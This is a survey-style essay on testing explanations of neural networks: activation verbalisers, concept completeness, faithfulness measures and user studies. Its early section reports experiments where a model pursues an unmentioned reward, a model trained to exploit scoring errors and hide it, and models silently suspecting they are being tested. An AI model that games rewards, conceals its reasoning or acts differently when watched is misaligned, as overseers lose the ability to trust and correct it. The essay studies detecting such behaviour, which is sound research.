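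The best reply is that researchers can test a description without using the reconstruction score. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activation and steered the model by the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In the rabbit example, the edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. This edit only replaced the word for reward with one for penalty, yet the model's choice of number changed in line with the new description. That result would be unexpected if the description had been as wrong as those in the toy case.

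Šekrst and Geld accept the result but point out that the evidence comes from the model's outputs, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the activation might be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the same steering. They are right about the score, but their point also implies that passing such a test can support a description. So far the support is modest. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model. In the rhyme experiment, replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

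Descriptions can also be tested against independently known facts. Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The training data included invented documents about a study of those errors. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder discovered the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named the study. But the verbaliser was a copy of the same model, so it could have named the study from what it learned in training. The oracle's answers about invented people were right less often, but they are better evidence that a description can come from the activation.

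Some evidence suggests that the reconstructor itself relies more on true claims than on false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that the error grew more when the claim was true. Deleting a false claim also increased the error more if the claim was related to the text. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that true claims are merely the closest on average. All of the deleted claims were about the text, so the result doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for claims about the model's own processing.

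Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of activations suggesting that the model suspected it was being tested. These appeared in more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower this percentage. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that merely encodes how artificial a prompt looks would behave in the same way. They conclude that the descriptions cannot be checked independently in exactly the cases the method is meant for.

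That goes too far, because a check that Šekrst and Geld themselves propose would work here too. An analyst can edit the claim, rebuild the activation and see whether the model behaves differently. The result would show whether the activation affects what the model does when it is tested, though not whether "suspicion" is the right word. Šekrst and Geld also recommend separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that describes what it does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until it passes such a check.

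### Reducing invented details

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses the simpler problem of descriptions that get the text wrong. In the paper's example, a sentence says that Carl Reiner hosted the Directors Guild of America Awards on 9 March 2002. A poor description might mention only an award ceremony or name the wrong host.

AVPO has two stages. First, an inverter reconstructs the source text from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question. Then a separate model answers questions using only the reconstructed text. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the mistake was already in the reconstruction. To train the inverter, the researchers generate eight candidate texts for each activation, score them for gist, detail, and matching names and numbers, and train the inverter to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

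AVPO was compared with five other methods. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activation into a model that has not been trained for the task, while LatentQA, activation oracles and UAV train a model to answer questions about the activation. The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders. On activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO scored 62.5 out of 100 for gist, 17.1 points more than the best alternative, and 62.4 for detail, 9.3 points more. The gist score came from an inverter smaller than Llama, and the detail score from one that was a copy of Llama.

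Preference training also had drawbacks with the smaller inverter. The share of texts that consisted largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, and the share of questions that received an answer fell from 96.5% to 88.9%. The same language model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores for gist and detail, so part of the improvement may reflect how that model scores texts. In a test on clinical summaries, scored by a different model, AVPO produced invented patient names far less often than the methods trained to answer questions.

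"Faithful" in the paper's title means faithful to the source text. A perfect inverter would return the sentence about the awards, which the user already has, without showing what the model did with it. AVPO can therefore reduce false details without resolving Šekrst and Geld's objection.

### No tests with lay users

Karvonen and colleagues, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and Li and colleagues do not report testing their descriptions on lay users. They checked answers against known facts or had language models grade them, and in some cases people graded a sample to check the automatic grader. Zhao and colleagues' scores also come from language models. Anyone can already try the technique on the website Neuronpedia (2026), which offers natural language autoencoders as a way to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English".

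In a simple first study, researchers could show people descriptions like the one of the Korean passage, ask which claims they believe, and then check those claims against the passage. Testing whether people also believe false claims about the model's processing would require activations whose role is already known from experiments.

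## Whether a concept explanation is faithful to the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the model's output. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but false. This may be worse than no explanation, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

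Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing, accept more of the right outputs and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

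Faithfulness also differs from the accuracy of concept predictions. If a bottleneck model detects a red spot on a woodpecker that has none, and therefore classifies the bird as a flicker, the explanation "red spot" is wrong about the bird but faithful to the model. A model can also predict every concept correctly but give an unfaithful explanation because leakage determines its answer.

### The completeness score

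Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for completeness, the degree to which a set of concepts suffices to recover the model's outputs. They measure how much of each concept an input contains and train a small network to turn these amounts back into an activation. The rest of the original model then computes an answer from that activation. The score compares the accuracy of these answers with the model's own:

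completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 0.10. If the model's accuracy is 0.90 and the accuracy from concepts alone is 0.74, the score is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8, which means the concepts preserve 80% of the model's advantage over guessing.

Kůr and colleagues point out that this accuracy is measured against the true labels, not the model's outputs. In the example, the score is 0.8 whether the answers from concepts agree with the model's on 64% of the inputs, 84%, or anything in between. Agreement is lowest if the two never err on the same input, and highest if the answers from concepts repeat all of the model's mistakes.

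The score applies to the whole set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, where each concept is present half the time. The full set scores 1, but removing any one concept lowers the score to 0 because the rest predict the output no better than chance. To assign each concept a share of the score, their method ConceptSHAP averages how much that concept adds over all the orders in which the concepts could be added.

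On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier of positive and negative opinions. A concept with harsh phrases ("worst", "awful") had an importance of 0.280, and one with milder complaints had 0.306. Yeh and colleagues then appended phrases typical of each concept to the test reviews. The harsh phrases lowered the average score for "positive" from 0.516 to 0.103, and the milder ones only to 0.364. They suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsh one misses. The results are compatible because importance measures how much a concept adds to the set, while appending phrases tests how strongly it moves the output. A user who reads only that a concept has an "importance" of 0.306 won't know which of these was measured.

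A complete set of concepts can also come with the wrong weights. Suppose a network computes its zebra score as 3 × stripes + 1 × grass, and an explanation lists both concepts but gives stripes a weight of 1 and grass a weight of 3. The set is complete because the amounts of stripes and grass are enough to compute the score. But for a picture with one unit of each, the explanation attributes three quarters of the score to grass, when three quarters came from stripes. A developer who believed the explanation would try to fix the network's reliance on grass, which is small.

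### Deleting and inserting concepts

An obvious way to check the weights is to remove the concepts that supposedly mattered and see whether the score falls, or to keep only those and see whether it holds up. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss the standard measures for parts of the input, and the same formulas work for concepts. If s is the model's score and R the set of concepts in the explanation, then

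comprehensiveness = s(everything) − s(everything except R)

sufficiency = s(everything) − s(only R)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low value for sufficiency.

The two can disagree. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to a picture's "zebra" score if it shows a striped body or striped legs, and 0.3 if it shows a mane. A picture with all three scores 0.9. One explanation is "striped body" and another is "mane."

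| Explanation | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped body | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mane | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The mane scores higher on comprehensiveness, because the striped legs make up for the body when it is removed, but the body scores higher on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between either of them and a third. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation should state and what it is for. In the United States, for example, lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons. They find that this setting justifies some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure but does not settle others.

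Deletion tests depend on removing a whole concept without changing anything else. Developers of concept methods have tried greying out the pixels, painting over them with plausible background, and setting the amount of the concept in the activation to zero. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that none of these methods guarantees a clean removal. The altered input or activation may also be unlike anything the network normally processes, in which case the network's response is poor evidence of its usual behaviour. In one attack on input-feature explanations, researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the explanations no longer showed its dependence on undesirable features.

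Kumar and Ahuja therefore reject deletion tests altogether. That seems too strict, since a deletion test at least runs the real model and can show that its output depends on something the explanation left out. More realistic changes, like the redrawn portraits from Bjøru and colleagues, reduce the problem but need a good generator. The striped-legs example would remain a problem even with perfect deletion, because these tests usually also assume that concepts contribute independently.

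### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Another approach uses a rule, called a surrogate, to compute an output from the explanation alone. If this output differs from the model's, the explanation has left something out or got something wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg say this test assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is often false. If every striped animal in the test pictures also has hooves, a surrogate that relies on hooves will make the same predictions as a network that relies on stripes. The test can distinguish the two only if it includes pictures of things like striped cushions or plain brown horses.

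### Randomising the model

A third test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), cited by Šekrst and Geld, argued that a method explains nothing about the original model if it gives the same output for the randomised one.

ConEx is an example of what this test could catch. A language model and a segmentation model choose its concepts, so the list for "shovel" would presumably be the same however the classifier worked. Only what ConEx computes from the classifier could change.

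The randomisation test assumes that the trained and randomised networks work so differently that a true explanation of one would be false of the other. That assumption is usually safe, but passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that arbitrarily assigned concepts such as "stripes" and "grass" to a network's weights would also pass, because its explanation would change when the weights did, even though both explanations would be wrong.

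All these tests are indirect, because nobody has a list of true explanations to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

### Surrogates that flatter the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja examined the surrogates that developers of discovery methods used to test their own explanations. ICE, a factorisation method similar to CRAFT, rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the rest of the network. ConceptSHAP does the same, but it rebuilds the activation with a trained network of about a million parameters.

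Neither surrogate uses the importance weights, so wrong weights can't lower the result. Both tests also check only the model's top answer or the score of the correct class. The user sees a few concepts with weights, but the tests measure what a large computation can extract from those concepts. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, getting from the concepts to the outputs took about 614,000 arithmetic operations for ICE and 205 million for ConceptSHAP, far more than a reader could do.

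Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), does only what a reader might do with the explanation, which is to multiply and add:

predicted score for a class = sum over its concepts of (importance × amount in the picture)

This takes about 200 operations in the same comparison. SURF reports the average error of the scores over all classes, and a second error for the probabilities:

probability error = ½ × sum over classes of |model's probability − surrogate's probability|

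This error is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. If the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.3. Comparing only the top answers would show no error, because both give the first class the highest probability.

To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built an explanation that had to be faithful. They used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. In its last layer, each class score is a weighted sum of the activation, so they used the direction of the class's weights as its only concept and the length of the weights as that concept's importance. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. For each version, they measured the share of pictures for which the surrogate matched the model's top answer, and the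 probability error.

| Surrogate | True concepts and weights | True concepts, random weights | Random concepts and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

An explanation with random weights got a perfect result on ICE's test. This is the stripes-and-grass problem on a real network. SURF detected the fault in both the probabilities and the class scores, whose average error rose from 0 to 2.70. The explanation's top answer still matched the model's for 97.5% of the pictures, so matching the top answer is a very lenient standard.

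The ConceptSHAP surrogate did far better with random concepts than with true ones. This result may be unfair to the completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues define by the best possible reconstruction of the activation. The true concepts contain the class scores themselves, apart from a constant, so they should score close to 1. The 9% therefore probably reflects failed training, or the way Kumar and Ahuja adapted the test. Failed training is still a practical problem, because anyone computing the completeness score has to train such a network and can't be sure that the training succeeded.

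### Seven discovery methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven discovery methods: ICE, ConceptSHAP, CRAFT, a sparse autoencoder, CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD. CDISCO finds directions with a method related to principal component analysis. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that finds its concepts in segmented regions of the pictures. Each method could use five concepts per output.

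The object classifier was the same ResNet-50. A MobileNetV2 predicted attributes of celebrity faces, and a vision transformer estimated people's ages. Some methods could not run on every network.

| Method | Objects: probability error | Objects: top answer matched | Faces: attribute accuracy | Age: error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0% | – |
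| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6% | – |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1% | – |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9% | 3.67 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaced about a fifth of the probability on average, and its age estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years. The network's own estimates were off by about five years. According to the 2025 preprint of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the sparse autoencoder also had the smallest errors on two other object classifiers. But on one, a VGG11, its probability error was 0.567 and it matched the network's top answer for only 62.4% of the pictures, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

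Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and then they levelled off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved slightly or got worse on at least one measure.

Kumar and Ahuja offer two reasons for the large errors. First, most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the "shovel" concepts fit badly when SURF uses them to compute a shovel score for a picture of a zebra. Second, most of the methods don't select concepts for how well they reproduce the scores. MCD reproduces the scores exactly if a remainder that no concept covers is included, but SURF sets this remainder to zero because nobody can interpret it.

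CRAFT's results probably also reflect a mismatch between its indices and the test. CRAFT ranks concepts by their Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and can't be negative, but SURF treats them as weights in a sum. In the shovel example, the crop with a score of 1.6 contained one unit of "handle" and two of "snow", with Sobol indices of 0.74 and 0.26. SURF would compute 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 2 = 1.26 and report an error of 0.34, although the indices correctly describe how much of the variation came from each concept. This may also be why CRAFT did worse than guessing on the faces, since a sum of positive numbers can't produce the negative score that means "absent".

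A bad SURF result shows that a user can't work out the model's output from the displayed numbers, though many users will assume they can. The ranking of concepts may still be correct. A developer whose method produces rankings should say so and test the rankings by deletion.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. It also doesn't test whether an explanation is useful to people. For example, the perfect explanation in the table explains the zebra score by how much of a single direction is present, and that direction could only be named "zebra".

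### What the completeness guarantees cover

Developers can also approach completeness mathematically. In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues proved that the quality of a rebuilt activation limits how incomplete the concepts can be. Their main theorem is

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original activation and the one rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the typical difference between the model's output and the output computed from the rebuilt activation. The completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concepts could achieve in predicting the model's outputs, rather than the true labels. L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activation.

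For example, the autoencoder that left out the handle rebuilt the activation (2, 3, 6) as (0, 2.1, 6.3), a distance of √4.9 = 2.21. The shovel score was 0.5 times the first unit plus 0.1 times the third, so L = √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51. Under the theorem, the score could change by at most 0.51 × 2.21 = 1.13, and it changed by 0.97, from 1.6 to 0.63.

The theorem applies only to methods that can rebuild the activation, such as factorisation and autoencoders, which excludes TCAV. L must also be finite, as it is for many common networks, but if many layers follow the chosen one, the available estimate of L may be so large that the limit is useless. All the errors are averages over a chosen collection of inputs and may be larger on others.

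Kůr and colleagues tested the limit on fidelity error on a ResNet-50 with five ways of finding concepts. The error never exceeded the limit, but it was only about a quarter of the limit before the final layer and a tenth of it at an earlier point. A developer can therefore conclude little from a large limit, though a small one is still reassuring.

If the output is a weighted sum of the concept amounts plus a constant, three common ways of computing a concept's contribution give the same result: adding the concept to an empty input, removing it from the full input, and multiplying its amount by the gradient. The contributions and the constant then add up exactly to the rebuilt output.

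Concept contributions need not add up to the model's output. In the shovel example, snow receives the whole rebuilt score of 0.63 and the handle receives nothing, although the handle contributed most of the network's own score. With the ResNet-50, the contributions from four of the five methods matched the rebuilt scores to within 0.00002, but those scores typically differed from the network's own by about 6. The fifth method used a nonlinear decoder to rebuild the activation, so its contributions did not add up exactly to the rebuilt score. The theorem's limit on this error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

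Accurate reconstruction and a low completeness error do not guarantee that the concepts mean anything to people or help them predict the model. If every unit of a layer counts as a concept, the reconstruction is perfect and the completeness error is zero, but the explanation is just the layer's activations.

### What a developer could claim

Suppose an explanation of a melanoma classifier uses five concepts from the last layer, including "irregular border", and passes every test. SURF gives a probability error of 0.05, deleting the concepts lowers the score by about as much as their weights predict, and randomising the network changes the explanation. The developer could then say that, for pictures like those in the test, these concepts and weights reproduce the classifier's probabilities with an average error of 0.05, and that the classifier's output depends on the concepts.

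That would be a strong result, but it covers only the last step of the computation. The tests don't show that the direction called "irregular border" responds to borders rather than to rulers beside the mole, so the name needs its own test on new pictures. They also don't rule out that a different set of concepts would fit equally well. An average error of 0.05 could mean that the surrogate agrees perfectly with the model on 95% of the pictures and disagrees completely on the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of input, or even between single inputs. For a doctor looking at one patient's picture, the developer could run the surrogate on that picture and show the error next to the explanation.

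## Whether people understand the model better

A faithful explanation of a melanoma classifier is useful to a doctor only if it helps her understand the classifier better. Researchers can measure her understanding by asking her how well she understands the classifier or by giving her a task that requires understanding it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and found that the two measures often disagree.

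### What understanding allows a person to do

Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Someone who understands it can name snow as the feature it uses, see that this is a bias, and predict which pictures it will get wrong, such as a husky in the snow that it will call a wolf.

People can have some of these abilities without the others. Rong and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked became better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when an output was wrong. In another study, by Arora and colleagues, a transparent model helped participants who had to edit an input to change the model's answer, but showed no benefit when they only had to predict the answer.

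It is easier to make people feel informed than to improve their performance on tasks. In the survey's comparison of explanations with no explanation, eight papers found that explanations made people feel they understood the model better, and three found no clear benefit. For task performance, eight papers found a benefit, and seven found that at least some explanations had no benefit or even did harm. Four of the papers are in both groups because their results were mixed.

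Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their understanding of a model lower after they had to apply it. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Questionnaires can also miss real gains in understanding. Cheng and colleagues found that showing people a model's workings improved their performance on tasks, but they did not report understanding the model significantly better.

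### Predicting the model's answer

The standard task measures simulatability, or how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a large version with saliency maps. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones.

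Some participants saw a saliency map with each picture in the learning phase, and others saw only the picture and the answer. A third group got a sham map, which marked whatever stood out in the picture and had nothing to do with the model, to check whether any map at all makes people pay more attention. Nobody saw an explanation during the test, because it could give away the answer. For example, if the map were red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", people would score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

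Participants had to predict the model's answer even when it was wrong. If a classifier labels 90% of pictures correctly, anyone who recognises the animals can predict its answer 90% of the time without understanding the model, and will fail only on the pictures where it behaves unexpectedly. In the two tasks with animals, Colin and colleagues therefore chose pictures so that the model misclassified half of them and knowledge of animals alone would give a score of 50%.

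People also learn from examples without any explanation, so a score means little until it is compared with that of the group without one. Colin and colleagues divide the first by the second:

utility = accuracy after learning with explanations / accuracy after learning without them

In the husky task, participants who learned with Grad-CAM explanations were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three sessions. Those without explanations were right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time. On average across the sessions, the Grad-CAM group's accuracy was 1.34 times that of the group without explanations.

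The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 240 for each task, or roughly 30 for each of six saliency methods and the two control groups. The first model, the husky classifier, relied on the background. The second distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the average accuracy over the three sessions.

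| Task | No explanation | Sham map | Best saliency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradient) |

Three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies, and three for the leaves, but only SmoothGrad was significantly better for both. None helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude from the sham maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves the group with sham maps did slightly better than the group with no explanation, so this is not well established.

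The methods that did best on a deletion test of faithfulness were among the least useful to participants. Colin and colleagues had a better explanation for the failure with the foxes. With the husky classifier, viewers only need to know where to look, because the map highlights the snow instead of the animal. With two kinds of fox, the map may highlight the ears of both, and the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears matters. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

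Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the idea is plausible and a good argument for concept explanations. A concept such as "large pointed ears" would give the viewer what the map leaves out, though nobody in these experiments saw a concept explanation.

### Concept explanations and what they are compared with

Studies that did test concept explanations give very different impressions of them, partly because they used different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compared ECO-Concept's explanations with no explanation and found a clear benefit. They found it even for beer reviews, where people already did well without explanations, presumably because anyone can tell whether a review is favourable. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concepts with example pictures and found only a small advantage. Their participants could also consult the explanation during the test, so the study measured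 how well people can apply an explanation, which is easier than learning from one.

Sixt and colleagues instead asked participants to find the attributes a classifier relied on. The researchers generated the pictures themselves, so they knew which attributes biased the classifier. They tested concept explanations and counterfactuals (pictures altered to change the classifier's answer). According to Rong and colleagues, neither helped people more than a simple baseline of example images for each class. Their survey also lists a study with audio recordings in which concept explanations made no significant difference to understanding.

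Example images are a demanding comparison for concept explanations. Someone who looks at twenty pictures that a classifier called "wolf" may notice the snow for herself, and the pictures take almost no work to produce. A concept explanation that helps only as much as the pictures may still be better than nothing, but it hardly justifies the work of finding and naming the concepts. Rong and colleagues recommend always including a group without explanations. If a study compares only explanation methods, one of them will come out best even if none of them helps.

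### Finding a fault without a warning

Participants in a simulatability test know what they are supposed to learn, but an engineer who checks a model before a hospital uses it may not know what faults to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by deliberately giving networks faults. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to all the training pictures of one class, so that a network could learn the cue instead of the class.

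To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if it then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the class with the cue. A sound network had to stay below 10% for every cue and every class.

They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants examined dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible false cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad saliency maps, TCAV scores, or the training pictures that most influenced an answer. A control group saw only the classifier's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

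| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when users don't know which cue to look for.

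The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than that. Even without a warning, people with saliency maps or TCAV scores rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, while the control group rated them equally. With TCAV, the gap was also one point after a warning. The warning seems to have made these participants more suspicious of both models, which lowered the flawed one's rating to below the middle of the scale. But a median of 3 would not stop anyone from using a flawed model. The ratings also don't show how many people identified the cue. Someone might give a 2 because she saw a high TCAV score for stripes, or because the whole chart looked odd.

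In tests without participants, the researchers applied TCAV to networks that estimate age from X-rays of the hand. They tested six concepts that a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between sound networks and networks that relied on the tag. When the researchers tested the tag itself, TCAV detected the reliance. An analyst who tested only the medical concepts would have no reason to suspect the tag, which helps explain why the warning matters for TCAV.

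Discovery methods are supposed to find concepts that the analyst hasn't thought of. Adebayo and colleagues briefly examined one that cuts pictures into regions and treats similar regions as a concept. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for the stripes or the blur. The method can't list a cue as a concept if it never separates that cue from the rest of the picture. Methods that search the activations don't depend on this step, and they found the carts and palm trees in Dreyer and colleagues' analysis of "ox". But in that analysis, experts were looking for faults with specialised software.

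Whether an explanation reveals a cue also depends on how visible the cue is. TCAV could detect the network's reliance on tags and stripes but not on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur directly. Saliency maps did badly on blur too. A highlighted tag has clear edges, but a map that highlights a blurred background looks much like one that highlights any other background. The maps were also more prone to false alarms than TCAV, often highlighting the tag even when the network ignored it. Someone who uses a saliency map to find a fault may therefore find one that doesn't exist, and a study that tests people only on flawed models would count this as a success.

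*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. Such a score may show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but a user study is still needed to find out whether a person would notice it.

### Recognising a concept

Many user studies of concept explanations test only whether people recognise the concepts. The odd-one-out tests of CRAFT and ECO-Concept do this, as does the study of ConEx by Elisha and colleagues, who showed 58 participants pictures with one concept highlighted. Participants tried to pick the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each represented by typical examples. They could choose up to three if they were unsure, or none.

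Participants chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE (an earlier discovery method) and 34.3% with MCD. They also said which candidates they recognised and described those in a word or two. They recognised 70.5% of the concepts from ConEx, 62.3% from MCD and 49.5% from ACE. MCD's concepts were easier to recognise than ACE's but harder to match, so people can recognise what a set of examples shows and still fail to find it in a new picture. Participants' descriptions of the same concept were also most alike for ConEx.

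These results show that ConEx communicates its concepts well, which is necessary for people to learn anything from its explanations. But they don't show that people understood the classifier. If the method highlights a golden retriever's ears, a participant can correctly pick "floppy ears" without knowing whether the classifier would still recognise the dog with its ears hidden. She could get every match right without even knowing what the classifier's answer was.

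ConEx should do well on such a test, because it selects concepts that are easy to name and to find in the pictures. Participants also rated how well ConEx's lists of concepts for ten classes matched those classes, and gave them 8.5 out of 10. A list can deserve a high rating even if the network doesn't use the concepts on it. To find out whether the explanations help people understand the network, Elisha and colleagues could have asked the same participants to predict its answers for new pictures and compared them with a group that had seen no explanations.

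### Language models in place of participants

Such a study becomes expensive when it compares many methods. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 per method and task. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the participants with language models and ran 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini for about $7 in total.

The explanations were for text classifiers that, for instance, matched short biographies to occupations or sorted film reviews into positive and negative. In the first phase of an experiment, a language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may then receive example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without any explanation. The score is the share of answers it predicts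 correctly.

Like people, language models have a lot of prior knowledge of the task. With the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, and Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini classified the texts without using the explanations. They therefore also ran versions that replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and in those versions explanations clearly helped.

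Some of that improvement may have little to do with understanding the classifier. If the explanation links Class_0 to "surgery" and "scalpel", the language model can infer that Class_0 means "surgeon" and then classify the texts itself. In versions without example texts, a language model that got no explanation could presumably only guess which class was which. The versions with examples are a fairer test, since the classifier's answers on those examples also give clues to what each class means.

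Poché and colleagues ranked the methods by how often each one led to a higher score than another under the same conditions, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how the methods compared with giving no explanation.

| Source of the concepts | Share won against no explanation |
|---|---|
| Non-negative factorisation | 65% |
| Independent component analysis | 57% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57% |
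| Single units of the network | 53% |
| Principal component analysis | 47% |
| Singular value decomposition | 44% |

Principal component analysis and the closely related singular value decomposition did worse than giving no explanation. Factorisation came first, but it beat the single units, which require no concept discovery, in only 53% of comparisons. The share of wins also doesn't show how much scores improved. Results again depended on the task. Giving no explanation was the worst option for the biographies, which had ten occupations to choose from, but the second best for one of the two collections of film reviews.

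Poché and colleagues described the concepts either by the five words that activated them most or by a label from a stronger language model. The words worked better. They come directly from the classifier, and a reader can see when they don't fit together, though they may be less elegant than a label such as "medical procedures".

Scores also tended to be higher for methods that preserved the classifier's outputs well and used few concepts per text. Their correlation with one measure of faithfulness was 0.46. Colin and colleagues had found a weak and possibly negative relationship when people used saliency maps. The studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ, but one possible reason is that a language model can use details that a person overlooks.

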